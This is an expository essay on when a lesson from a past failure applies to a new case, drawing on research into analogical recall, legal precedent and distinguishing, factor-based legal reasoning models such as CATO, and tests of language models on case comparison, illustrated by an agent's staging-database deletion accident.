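127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100.

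After solving several problems with the same method, people had to measure out 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3 units. The practised method still worked (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), but it was much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3 units. Most of them kept using the long method, while people without the practice usually found the short one. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with a familiar method the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

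With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, and only the short one (28 − 3) works. Many of the practised solvers failed this problem, although it is easy for anyone without that practice. The long method had given the right answer in the previous problem with only some extra pouring, so they had no reason to look for another. Likewise, people can fail to notice that a lesson has stopped being useful if following it still leads to an acceptable result.

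### The dispute over how much structure counts

Some psychologists think the classic experiments underestimate people. Kevin Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette argued in 2000 that people who choose their own analogies to support an argument depend much less on surface features. Outside the laboratory, people draw on events they know well and have thought about, not on one of 32 short stories they read a week earlier. But a collection of the analogies people produce doesn't show how many good ones they missed. People may also have made up some of the cases instead of recalling them.

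Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) pose a more direct challenge in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* In three experiments, they found that shared structure was a better cue for recall than surface similarity. In one of their stories, a pizza seller gives generous advice to a rival who has set up nearby, and the rival moves away in thanks. One earlier story had the same plot, but with two girls attracted to the same boy. Another shared only the pizza, and its two sellers switched to selling German sausages. Minervino and Trench report that people recalled the story with the matching plot about 80% of the time, nearly four times as often as the other pizza story.

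Raynal and colleagues also object that the earlier "surface" stories weren't purely superficial. In both bird stories, for example, someone tries to prevent an attack by giving the attacker something he wants. People might have recalled the hawk story because of this shared piece of plot. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Gentner and colleagues also tested stories that shared characters with the original and almost nothing else. These led people to recall the original 17% of the time, compared with 7% for stories that shared only the plot.

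Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as surface similarity. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020) tested this with new stories in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*. Some stories shared objects and individual actions with the test story but connected them in an entirely different way. In the second experiment, people recalled 97% of these and only 28% of the stories with a matching plot. When the competing stories shared only objects, the two rates were almost equal, at 72% and 71%. The pizza story in Raynal's experiments shared only a few objects and no actions, so it was a weak competitor.

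The number of stories also matters. Raynal's participants had read only six to eight, few enough to compare one by one with the new story. Minervino and Trench therefore tested memories formed outside the laboratory. Argentine adults read an invented story about geologists who recreate earthquakes from one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert. An engineer warns that such experiments can escape human control, the vibrations spread during an inspection, and the project ends. The plot is roughly that of *Jurassic Park*, but the earthquakes and a helicopter flown by a rescue firefighter come from *San Andreas*, a film with an unrelated plot.

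The participants then listed any films that had come to mind as they read. Of the 50 who knew both films well, 52% named *San Andreas* and 14% named *Jurassic Park*. In a second experiment with well-known news events, 38.5% of 52 people recalled the surface match and 5.8% recalled the structural one. *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* (2024), a journal article with the same design, reaches the same conclusion. However, each of these experiments used only one test story. Someone can also know *Jurassic Park* well without having thought of it as a story about an artificial phenomenon that escapes control.

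How people thought about a case when they first met it also affects whether they use it later. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2017), in *Challenging the superficial similarities superiority account for analogical retrieval*, conclude that structure can dominate recall if people have stored a case in abstract terms. Needham and Begg had 60 students read five stories. Half tried to memorise them, and half tried to explain why the solution in each was correct. Nearly all the explanations were wrong, and an experimenter then gave both groups the right ones. The students who had tried to explain solved 90% of the matching problems without a hint, compared with 69% for the memorisers. In recall tests in the same series of experiments, memorisers remembered the stories better, so someone can remember an accident clearly and still not think of it when it matters.

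Structural similarity seems to guide recall best when people have few cases to search, or have already worked out what a case is an example of. Surface similarity has the advantage when people search a lifetime of memories without a prompt, as they usually do when they are about to repeat an old mistake. This isn't settled. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2018), in *Structural similarity superiority in a free-recall*, found that more people retrieved mainly structural matches than mainly surface matches. Most of the experiments also tested recall of successful solutions or story plots, and warnings from past failures may be easier or harder to recall.

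### Dismissing an accident that happened elsewhere

People in an organisation may read a report of an accident that is relevant to them and still decide that it doesn't apply. Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, describe how people who review an accident elsewhere focus on real or imagined differences between its circumstances and their own. For example, an engineer who reads about the staging accident might say that her company uses another brand of database, has more experienced staff and doesn't have that cleanup script. All of this could be true without making her company's labels any more reliable.

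Cook and Woods describe a chemical fire in the clean room of a large factory that made high-technology products. It broke out while staff were maintaining a machine. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out by cutting off the flow of chemicals to the machine. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of an event that should have served as a warning. Cook and Woods attribute this to pressures that lead people to discount accidents or distance themselves from them.

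The case shows that a capable organisation can fail to learn in this way, but not how often this happens. Cook and Woods chose this single case because it illustrates their point, and they interpreted it with hindsight, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was. To estimate how common the error is, researchers would need to know how many other warnings staff had set aside for good reasons. Looking for differences is not itself a mistake, since an agent in case A has to notice one to see that the staging note no longer applies.

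The laboratory studies give little idea of how strong these pressures are. The students who rated stories for Gentner and colleagues lost nothing by calling two of them a good match, but a plant manager who accepts that a fire elsewhere could also happen at their own plant may have to stop production and admit that the plant has been unsafe.

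## How do courts decide that a precedent does not apply?

Judges can also have a motive for finding differences between cases, since an earlier case may require a result they think is wrong. But unlike a plant manager who dismisses a fire elsewhere, a judge usually has to explain in public why an earlier case doesn't govern a new one. Lawyers in common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, have argued over these explanations for centuries.

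A precedent is a past decision that later courts must treat as part of the law. Most cases don't create one, because the two sides agree about the law and dispute only what happened. When they disagree about the law, the court has to rule on it. The ruling that binds later courts is called the case's ratio, short for *ratio decidendi* or "reason for deciding". Remarks that the court didn't need for its decision are not binding.

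If a new case falls within the ratio of a higher court's decision, a lower court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because a difference in the facts justifies a different result. If the case falls outside the ratio, the court doesn't have to do either, so its duty depends heavily on how broadly it reads the ratio.

### How far a ruling reaches

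In 1928 Mrs Donoghue was drinking ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland, when the remains of a snail slid out of the opaque bottle. She sued the manufacturer for making her ill. Although she had no contract with the company, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) that she could have a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* discusses how a lawyer should describe the thing that harmed her. It was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that can injure people if its maker is careless. If the ratio (the principle that binds later courts) is about beverages, it covers contaminated lemonade but not tinned meat. If it is about consumables, it covers both. Either of the last two descriptions would also cover a shirt that burns the skin.

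The other facts can be described at several levels too. Lücke (1989) recounts in *Ratio Decidendi* how the legal theorist Julius Stone used this to argue that a case has no single ratio. If a judgment rests on four facts and each can be described in four ways, the judgment could stand for any of 4⁴ = 256 rulings.

In 1930 Arthur Goodhart, another legal theorist, proposed that the ratio consists of the decision and the facts the judge treated as "material". Frederick Schauer objects to this in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), using a New York case from 1916. The court held the Buick Motor Company liable to a driver injured by a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. These facts and the result don't show whether the case is about Buicks, wheels, cars or consumer products. If another legal rule settles which facts are material, that rule decides the next case and the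 precedent adds nothing.

According to Schauer, courts can decide whether a precedent applies by reading the reasons the earlier court gave. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which made it harder to sue newspapers for libel, the US Supreme Court described a police commissioner as a "public official" and the newspaper as "the press". The ruling therefore applied from the start to any public official suing the press.

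Some courts give no reasons. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the buyer and seller of a cargo of cotton were each thinking of a different ship called *Peerless*. The judgment was one sentence in favour of the defendants, and Lücke notes that generations of lawyers have debated its effect. The note "never run the cleanup script on staging" also gives no reason, so a later reader can't tell whether it is about that script, staging databases or trusting labels.

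### Which differences justify a different result

Even when the ratio is clear, a court may find that a case within it deserves a different result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with trust property, which a trustee holds for someone else's benefit. A trustee wrongly gives some of it away. The recipient pays nothing but acts in good faith, unaware that the trustee is doing wrong. The court orders the recipient to return the property, and its ratio has three conditions:

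(i) received trust property + (ii) in breach of trust + (iii) paid nothing → must return it.

In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since relied on the gift, for example by using the property as security for a loan. All three conditions hold, so the old ratio covers the case. The court can nevertheless distinguish the precedent with a narrower ruling:

(i) + (ii) + (iii) + (iv) relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it → may keep it.

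Such a ruling must meet two formal limits. It must keep every condition of the old ratio, and it must still support the result of the old case. This ruling keeps every condition, and the first recipient would still have to return the gift because he or she had not relied on it. A ruling that anyone who relied on receiving trust property may keep it would break the first limit, because it drops the condition that the recipient paid nothing. A ruling that people who paid nothing may keep the property if they acted in good faith would break the second, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and would have kept the property.

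Setting aside the staging note in case A meets both limits. The new ruling would let the agent run the script on staging if the engineers have confirmed that the database is separate from the live one. This ruling keeps the note's conditions, adds one, and still forbids the action that caused the accident.

However, the limits rule out very little. In *Reasoning by Precedent*, Stevens (2018) imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for doing the same, and claims this is consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. A judge could likewise add "and has red hair" to the three trust conditions without breaking either limit, as long as the first recipient had some other hair colour. In the lecture *Precedent in English Law*, Leggatt (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gives a real example that comes close. Lord Denning disliked an earlier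 House of Lords decision about a paint shop, and said it might bind the court "if there is another such paint shop anywhere", but not otherwise.

In 1950, a New York court had a better reason for distinguishing the Buick case. Someone injured by a machine for cutting the tops off onions had sued its manufacturer. The court held that the Buick ruling covered only defects that a user couldn't reasonably discover, whereas the danger of this machine was obvious. Unlike a difference in hair colour, this difference affects how far users can protect themselves, and therefore how much of the blame belongs to the manufacturer.

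The legal scholar Steinman would require courts to spell out such a connection. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Steinman argues that when an earlier court has stated a rule, a later court that wants to distinguish its case must state a distinguishing rule that justifies the different result. Merely pointing to a different fact is not enough. It would be useful to ask the same of engineers who dismiss an accident by listing how their own plant differs. But this requirement leaves open what counts as a justification, and legal philosophers disagree about that because they disagree about what a precedent is.

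### Precedents as rules

Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Schauer have each defended a version of the view that a precedent lays down a rule. On this view, the first trust case creates the rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it, and later courts apply that rule much as they would apply a statute. This explains why lawyers separate the ratio from everything else in a judgment, and why people can plan around court decisions.

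The view that precedents lay down rules has trouble explaining distinguishing, because a rule that any later court may narrow hardly seems like a rule. Defenders reply that courts have a limited power to amend earlier rules. But this means that lower courts can amend rules set by higher courts, even though they can't overrule them, and Leggatt finds it unclear why lower courts should have this power. Lawyers don't think of distinguishing as amendment either. In their view, the second trust case didn't change the law, which had always contained distinctions that the first court had no need to mention.

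Two proposed restrictions would make the power to distinguish less strange. One, which draws on Raz, is that a later court may make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. The other is Schauer's presumption against distinguishing, under which a judge would assume that the ratio applies and depart from it only for an especially strong reason, as with an exception to a statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that courts observe neither restriction. They introduce distinctions without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and they don't usually treat distinguishing as needing special justification. That counts against the presumption as a description of what judges do, but it could still be good advice.

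Alexander and Emily Sherwin go further and would abolish distinguishing. They argue that because any two cases differ in some way, a judge who may distinguish can always avoid a precedent, so the precedent doesn't constrain anyone. Stevens reports that they admit their strict rules can't account for distinguishing, but consider this a minor drawback if precedents actually bind judges.

A strict rule could do serious harm, though. The recipient who borrowed against the gift would have to give it back simply because the first court never thought about loans. Stevens points out that if courts tried to list every exception in advance, reading the rule might take as long as deciding the case without it.

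Famous cases also make precedents look easier to avoid than they are, because those cases are a biased sample. Schauer notes that people seldom litigate a dispute that a precedent clearly settles, and are even less likely to appeal. When he wrote, the US Supreme Court was hearing barely 70 cases a year out of more than 9,000 petitions. In the federal appeals courts below it, over 80% of decisions were unanimous and not considered worth publishing officially. These figures suggest that judges in many cases have little room to distinguish a precedent, though they don't show how often precedent changed a judge's mind.

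Another problem for the rule account is that some important precedents contain no clear rule. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses one example, *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). In that case, a California court allowed claims for emotional injury but offered only loose guidelines for judging them. At least one later court read these as factors to weigh rather than as conditions every claim had to meet. A dissenting judge complained that the trial courts would have to work out the details, such as how soon after the event the injury must appear.

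### Precedents as principles

Michael Moore and Stephen Perry hold that a precedent's binding force comes from the justification for the decision. Leggatt quotes an earlier version of this idea from Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century chief justice, who said that precedents "serve to illustrate principles". On this account, a court can distinguish a precedent whenever its justification doesn't extend to the new facts.

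In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Decades later, a man who had taken part in the 1916 murder of Rasputin, the adviser to the Russian royal family, sued the broadcaster CBS for invasion of privacy over a television film about the murder. CBS relied on the Palmer case, but the court decided that it did not apply because the murder wasn't directly connected with the money the man was seeking.

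The trust cases fit less well. The first recipient had to return the property partly because nobody can transfer a greater interest than they have, and that reason applies just as much to the recipient who took out the loan. The second court finds only that the recipient's reliance on the gift outweighs the old justification, not that the justification no longer applies. Moore can reply that a court must follow the set of principles that best fits and justifies all the past decisions together, and that this set may well include one that protects people who rely on gifts.

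But that reply makes it harder to see why the ratio matters. Courts must follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio. If the underlying principles were binding, courts would also have to extend a precedent to every case those principles covered, but in practice they are free not to.

### Precedents as decisions on the balance of reasons

Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that a precedent is a decision about which side had the better reasons on the facts of one case. The first trust court weighed the recipient's good faith and the security of property transactions against the claim of the beneficiary, the person for whom the trustee held the property, and found the beneficiary's claim stronger. A later court must treat that decision as correct, but it can ask whether an additional fact, such as the loan, makes the recipient's side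 stronger.

This also explains the second formal limit. A court can't distinguish the first case on the ground of good faith, because the first court already weighed that fact. Relying on it would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, describes formal models that build on the same idea. In these models, a court may depart from an earlier weighing only if the new case has a set of opposing reasons that the earlier case lacked.

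A difference can also make a precedent apply more strongly. Lücke discusses a 1925 case about a mother who died of shock after seeing an accident that threatened her child. Suppose an earlier court had awarded damages for the death of an unrelated bystander. A judge who then refused damages for the mother because she was not a mere bystander would be defying the precedent, since her case is stronger. Similarly, if one live service depended on the database in the staging accident and ten depend on the bucket in case B, that difference is a reason for more caution.

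The main difficulty for Lamond's account comes from judges who think the precedent was wrong. A judge who thinks the reasons never supported making the first recipient return the property might use any new fact, such as the property being land instead of jewellery, to say that the balance favours the new recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the new fact must itself strengthen the case against the earlier result. If land raises no special considerations, the judge has to follow the precedent. This reply assumes that judges can compare the strength of reasons across cases, and Alexander doubts that they generally can.

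Defenders of rules have other replies. McBride's *No Reasons* (2018) argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account in important ways, so Lamond's criticisms may not all apply to it. Leggatt thinks that English lawyers get by with a mixture of approaches. Even so, Lamond's account explains the most about distinguishing. It shows why a new fact can change the result but an old one can't, and why the judge has to say which side the new fact supports. The rule account better explains why anyone would want judges to have less freedom than Lamond's account gives them.

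### What an agent can borrow from the courts

Courts follow some precedents that they believe are wrong. Justice Byron White dissented from *Miranda v. Arizona*, the US Supreme Court's 1966 decision on the questioning of suspects, but felt obliged to follow it in a 1981 case. Courts do this partly because people need to know what the law is before they sign a contract or build a factory, and partly because judges couldn't get through their work if every old decision could be challenged in every new case. Fairness alone wouldn't justify following a wrong precedent, since the fact that a mistake harmed one person is no reason to harm another.

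An agent's lesson is mainly evidence about what causes failures, and it deserves only as much trust as the evidence behind it. By contrast, a legal precedent can stand even if its facts were never proven. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, one of the parties died before trial, so no court established whether there was a snail in the bottle. The precedent still holds because it depends on the facts the Lords assumed. But if the company's logs showed that a faulty update had deleted the customer records before the cleanup script ran, the staging note would have lost its basis. The agent should then delete the note and write a new one about the update, rather than distinguish the old note and so preserve a false lesson. A court can't delete a higher court's decision in this way.

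Authority does matter when the instruction comes from someone else. If the company's security team has banned the script on staging, the agent shouldn't revise the ban as it would its own conclusion. Other people may also have made plans that depend on the ban. If the agent thinks case A is an exception, it should ask the team.

In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (2008), Schauer separates precedent from analogy. People choose an analogy from many candidates because it helps them reach or defend a decision, as when the first President Bush compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler before going to war with Iraq. A precedent, by contrast, binds a judge who might prefer to ignore it. Courts also use past cases as analogies when the new facts fall outside the ratio, but these analogies vary in weight and aren't binding. In legal terms, case A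 calls for distinguishing, while case B falls outside the wording of the note, so the note can apply to it only by analogy.

An agent's own lessons are like analogies in that the agent has no duty to follow them. But Schauer also observes that people don't pick analogies that would stop them from doing what they already think is a good idea, and a lesson from failure is useful only if it sometimes stops the agent in that way. An agent eager to finish a cleanup may look for helpful past cases, find ten harmless cleanups, and pass over the one that destroyed the records. Like a precedent, the warning therefore has to come up whether or not it suits the agent's plan.

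Schauer's presumption also applies to agents, but for them its strength should depend on the possible losses. It should be very strong for the staging note, and reversed for a lesson where needless caution would do more harm than the failure it is meant to prevent.

Alexander and Sherwin's proposal can also make sense for an agent that is bad at judging differences. Under a strict ban on distinguishing, the agent always follows the staging note, which loses 950 units over a hundred occasions if the database is live on five of them. Suppose instead that the agent may distinguish and correctly recognises all 95 safe occasions, but wrongly ignores the note on a fraction *q* of the five dangerous ones, losing 1000 units each time. Its expected loss is then 5000 × *q*, so the strict ban is better if *q* is above 19%.

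The second formal limit gives the agent a simple way to reduce *q*. Before relying on a fact to distinguish the past case, it can check whether that fact was also true then. Reasons to go ahead such as "this database is labelled as disposable" and "the task description calls this routine maintenance" cannot distinguish the accident if they were also true that day. The engineers' confirmation that the databases are now separate is new. To make this comparison, the agent needs a record of the facts of the accident as well as the lesson it drew from them.

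## Can the differences that matter be computed?

To check whether a reason for going ahead was already true on the day of the accident, an agent only has to compare two lists of facts, which a computer can do exactly. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built on this idea since 1987, when Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO, a program that generates arguments about American trade secret cases. In these cases, a company (the plaintiff) claims that a former employee or a competitor (the defendant) wrongly took its confidential information.

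### Describing a case as a list of factors

HYPO placed each case on scales called dimensions. One was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Another was the strictness of the plaintiff's security, from minimal measures up to restrictions on its own employees. In the 1990s Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO, a successor that taught law students to distinguish cases. CATO replaced the scales with 26 factors, which are types of fact that count for or against a particular decision. Each factor is either present or absent. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant knew that the information was confidential, and it favours the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures. CATO represents a past case as the factors for each side and the name of the winner.

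With cases in this form, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, can define a distinction exactly. It is a factor that either

- favoured the winner of the past case and is missing from the current one, or
- favours the side that lost the past case and is new in the current one.

All other differences make the old result easier to justify, so they give no reason to depart from it. In an example from the same paper, Company B lost its lawsuit against a former employee because it had no security measures. In the current case, Company A also had none and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but its employee knew that the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge is the only distinction, because it is new and helps the plaintiff. The waiver is also a difference, but it helps the defendant, the side that won the earlier case.

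### When a difference is significant

CATO uses a hierarchy to determine which distinctions matter, with factors at the bottom, broader "concerns" above them and legal issues at the top. The employee's knowledge supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which bears on whether the two sides had a confidential relationship. The missing security measures and the waiver belong to a different branch, about whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret.

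Company A's lawyer can use the hierarchy to emphasise the distinction. Nothing in the past case suggested that the employee had notice of confidentiality, so Company A has an argument that Company B lacked. The defendant's lawyer could downplay the distinction if the past case contained some other factor showing notice, but it doesn't. If Company B's employee had signed a non-disclosure agreement, for example, the lawyer could reply that that employee had notice too, and Company B still lost.

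Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. Both conditions are necessary because a factor can support several concerns, so lawyers may be able to emphasise it under one and downplay it under another. Some links in the hierarchy are weaker than others, and weak support for a concern doesn't count if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to that concern.

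The same test applies to the engineer who dismisses the staging accident because her company doesn't have that cleanup script. If the script is a factor in the past case, under the concern "the action will delete data", then its absence from case B is a distinction. That distinction is easy to downplay because the expiry rule in case B also deletes data. It would be significant if nothing in case B deleted data.

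### When a past case settles the current one

CATO produces arguments for both sides and leaves the decision to its user. The philosopher John Horty described two models of when past cases leave the decision-maker no choice.

In the result model, a past case forces its outcome on the current case if there are no distinctions between them, meaning that the current case has every factor that favoured that outcome and no new opposing factor. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning, in which any remaining difference leaves the current case at least as strong as the past one.

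The staging accident needs only three factors:

- *U*: the agent has not itself checked what the label refers to (favours stopping)
- *I*: the deletion is irreversible (favours stopping)
- *A*: the user asked for the cleanup (favours proceeding)

All three were present in the past case. The agent proceeded, but it should have stopped, so stopping is the decision to record. Now suppose a current case has only *U* and *A*, because a full backup makes the deletion reversible. *I* favoured stopping, so its absence is a distinction, and under the result model the agent may decide either way.

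Horty's reason model also uses the reason given for the past decision. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, treat each decision as a ranking, in which the stated reason outranks all the losing factors taken together. Later decisions have to be consistent with the rankings already made. If *R* is the set of factors in the reason and *O* is the set of opposing factors in the past case, the decision establishes that

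*R* > *O*.

The past case then forces its outcome whenever the current case contains all of *R* and has no opposing factors outside *O*.

Suppose the stated reason for stopping was *U* alone. The past case then establishes that *U* > *A*. The agent must stop in the current case too, because proceeding would mean ranking *A* above *U*, which contradicts the past case. The missing *I* makes no difference because it was not part of the reason.

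In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon (2023) sees the reason model's ability to settle more cases than the result model as an advantage. For an agent, this is an advantage only if the stated reason is right. If the reason is *U* alone, the agent has to stop even when a backup would make the mistake easy to repair. If irreversibility was part of why stopping was right, the reason should have been *U* and *I* together, and the past case would no longer settle the current one. Horty and Bench-Capon point out that a court can constrain later courts less by including more factors in its reason. They also take the reason as given, although judges rarely state it explicitly. An agent's log of a failure may not include one either.

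### Adding a new fact

In case A, the engineers have confirmed that the staging database is separate from the live one. This factor, *V* ("separation verified"), favours proceeding. If the agent still hasn't checked the label itself and the deletion is still irreversible, *U* and *I* favour stopping, while *A* and *V* favour proceeding. Because *V* is a new opposing factor, neither model forces the agent to stop. The past case established that *U* outranks *A*, but not that it outranks *A* and *V* together.

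If the agent proceeds, the reason it records will bind it later, and it has three candidates:

| Reason for proceeding | Ranking it creates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | *A* > *U* and *I* | Contradicts the past case |
| *V* | *V* > *U* and *I* | Forces the agent to run the script on a separate database even if nobody asked |
| *A* and *V* | *A* and *V* > *U* and *I* | Allows this cleanup and commits the agent to little else |

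The last reason is the best. Together, the two records form a rule that the agent must stop if it hasn't checked the label, unless the user has asked for the cleanup and the engineers have confirmed the separation. Courts add exceptions to a rule in the same way when they distinguish a precedent.

The models show only that the past doesn't rule out proceeding on the basis of *V*, not that *V* is a good enough reason to proceed. They also prevent a judge from distinguishing a case on the grounds that the new defendant has red hair, but only because nobody would put hair colour on the list of factors.

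A program can also use these definitions to find lessons that conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example with three trade secret cases. The plaintiff won the first. The second had more factors for the plaintiff and fewer against, yet the defendant won. Under the first case, the plaintiff must win the third, but under the second, the defendant must win it. An agent with hundreds of notes could run the same check. If it finds a conflict, either one of the notes is wrong or the list of factors is missing one that explains the difference.

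Factors that are only present or absent can't express degree, so some researchers have gone back to HYPO's dimensions. Suppose three live services depended on the database in the past accident and two depend on the database in the current case. If the records include these numbers, the result model no longer forces the agent to stop, because two services are a weaker reason to stop than three. Under some versions of the reason model, the agent would still have to stop if it had recorded its reason in the past case as "at least one live service depends on the data".

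### Should broader concerns be binding?

Both models compare cases factor by factor, so a past case can't help decide a current case that shares none of its factors. In 2023, two groups of researchers proposed using CATO's hierarchy to extend the models. Under this extension, if a past decision ranked one concern above another, that ranking would hold in later cases, even if different factors raised those concerns.

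Bench-Capon objects with two trade secret cases. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the plaintiff had taken security measures, but a competitor could have reverse engineered the secret by studying the product. The plaintiff won. In *MBL (USA) Corp. v. Diekman*, the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information, and the defendant won. In the hierarchy, both cases are conflicts between protection of the information and its availability. If *Mason* had established that protection outranks availability, the plaintiff should have won *MBL* too. But information that competitors already know is much more available than information they could only get by reverse engineering. Bench-Capon concludes that only the basic factors should bind later decisions, and that the broader concerns should be used to explain them.

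Prakken and van Woerkom, in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, reply that a concern can hold to different degrees. In Bench-Capon's example, two parents are deciding whether their children may have ice cream. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and he got ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If Max's case showed that good behaviour at home outranks bad behaviour at school, Emma would have to get ice cream too. Prakken and van Woerkom instead score each child's behaviour at home, 2 for Max and 3 for Emma. Emma does at least as well as Max at home, but he never interrupted a teacher, so his case can't show that her behaviour at school was good enough, and the parents may refuse her ice cream.

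If Emma had been only inattentive, like Max, the parents would have to give her ice cream. The hierarchy would then be useful, because it allows making a bed to count in place of folding clothes. However, Prakken and van Woerkom supply the scores of 2 and 3 themselves, and in a real dispute someone would have to justify those scores.

Whether an agent compares cases by basic factors alone or also by broader concerns affects which kind of error it risks. Suppose the past accident involved a misleading label that went unchecked. The current case has no such label, but the documentation listing which services use a database is out of date. In both cases, the agent doesn't know what depends on the data. If only basic factors count, the agent may miss this analogy. If the broader concern counts, the agent will stop, but it may also stop when the documentation is only a day old and almost certainly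 right. Treating the concern as a matter of degree would help, provided the agent can estimate the degree.

### The cost of choosing factors

Case B has the same factors as the accident. The agent hasn't checked what the label "test" refers to, the expiry rule deletes files irreversibly, and someone has asked for lower storage costs. *U*, *I* and *A* are all present, so both models force the agent to stop, even though the task involves no script or database. But this works only because a person drew the analogy before the program ran, by deciding that trusting the label "staging" and trusting the label "test" are the same type of fact.

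Identifying the factors is also slow. Horty and Bench-Capon note that judges rarely if ever mention factors, so an analyst has to find them in the text of each decision. For trade secrets, analysts could use legal treatises that summarise what courts consider. Even so, one analyst may record as a single factor what another splits into three. Horty and Bench-Capon therefore give no weight to the number of factors on each side, and one factor can outweigh several. They found no large-scale test of the approach against what courts do, though studies with students showed that CATO was effective for teaching.

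CATO's 26 factors cover one area of American law. A software company would need others for databases, payments and access rights, and no list made in advance would cover every new kind of accident. A missing factor can also be ambiguous. If "separation verified" is absent from a record, the agent may have found the databases connected, or it may never have checked. These situations call for different actions, so the list needs a separate factor for each.

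### How well language models find significant distinctions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can do CATO's reasoning when someone else has already chosen the factors. They generated pairs of trade secret cases with four factors in each case. The models received the factors as codes, along with the definitions and, where needed, a diagram of the hierarchy. A program that applied fixed rules supplied the correct answers. In three tasks of 253 questions each, the models had to list all the distinctions, judge whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, and list all the significant distinctions.

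Every model listed the distinctions perfectly. On the other two tasks, their accuracy varied widely:

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30% | 0% |

The last task gave a model credit only if its whole list was right, which explains part of the fall but not all of it. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in about 51% of questions (0.92⁸), more than twice its actual score. It seems to have had further trouble finding the distinctions and judging them all at once.

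In one question, gpt-oss-120b classified a factor as significant because it found nothing in the past case that could replace it. It missed another factor in the past case that supported the same legal issue by a different path through the hierarchy. An agent that makes this mistake will treat an unimportant difference as important, and may set aside a lesson that applies.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models used more reasoning on questions they got wrong. GPT-5, for example, wrote an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) before its wrong answers about the role of a distinction and 3,081 before its right ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less before its wrong answers on both of the harder tasks. Harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the pattern doesn't show that reasoning does harm, and Qwen3 scored far higher with reasoning than without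 it.

The 2025 models in this test are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. The weakness also matters less for an agent that can run programs, because once the factors are known, it can leave the comparison to a program like the one that supplied the test's correct answers. The agent would still have to identify the factors in a messy real situation, whereas the test provided them.

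### How newer models respond to past cases

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on refund, warranty and claim requests described in ordinary language, which the models decided under written policies. In one request, a guest asked Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The request was a close call because the policy covered amenities that didn't work but excluded minor inconveniences.

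With each request, the models saw three past cases that were almost identical to it. In some sets, the facts were clearly worse for the guest, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. In others they were clearly better, such as a flat with no hot water at all. The researchers also changed the decision recorded for the past cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model they studied most closely, approved 51.5% of requests when it saw no past cases, and otherwise approved these shares:

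| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases called for denial | Past cases called for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 58.5% | 34.6% |
| Deny | 32.1% | 6.4% |

By *a fortiori* reasoning, the correctly decided past cases should not have settled these requests. Denying a refund to a guest with a crooked shower head, for example, doesn't determine whether a guest who ran out of hot water should get one. Yet approval fell to 32.1% when the model was shown weak requests that had been correctly denied, and to 40.0% when it was shown strong ones that had been correctly approved. The comparison is a little rough because some of the past cases depended on a different part of the policy from the current request.

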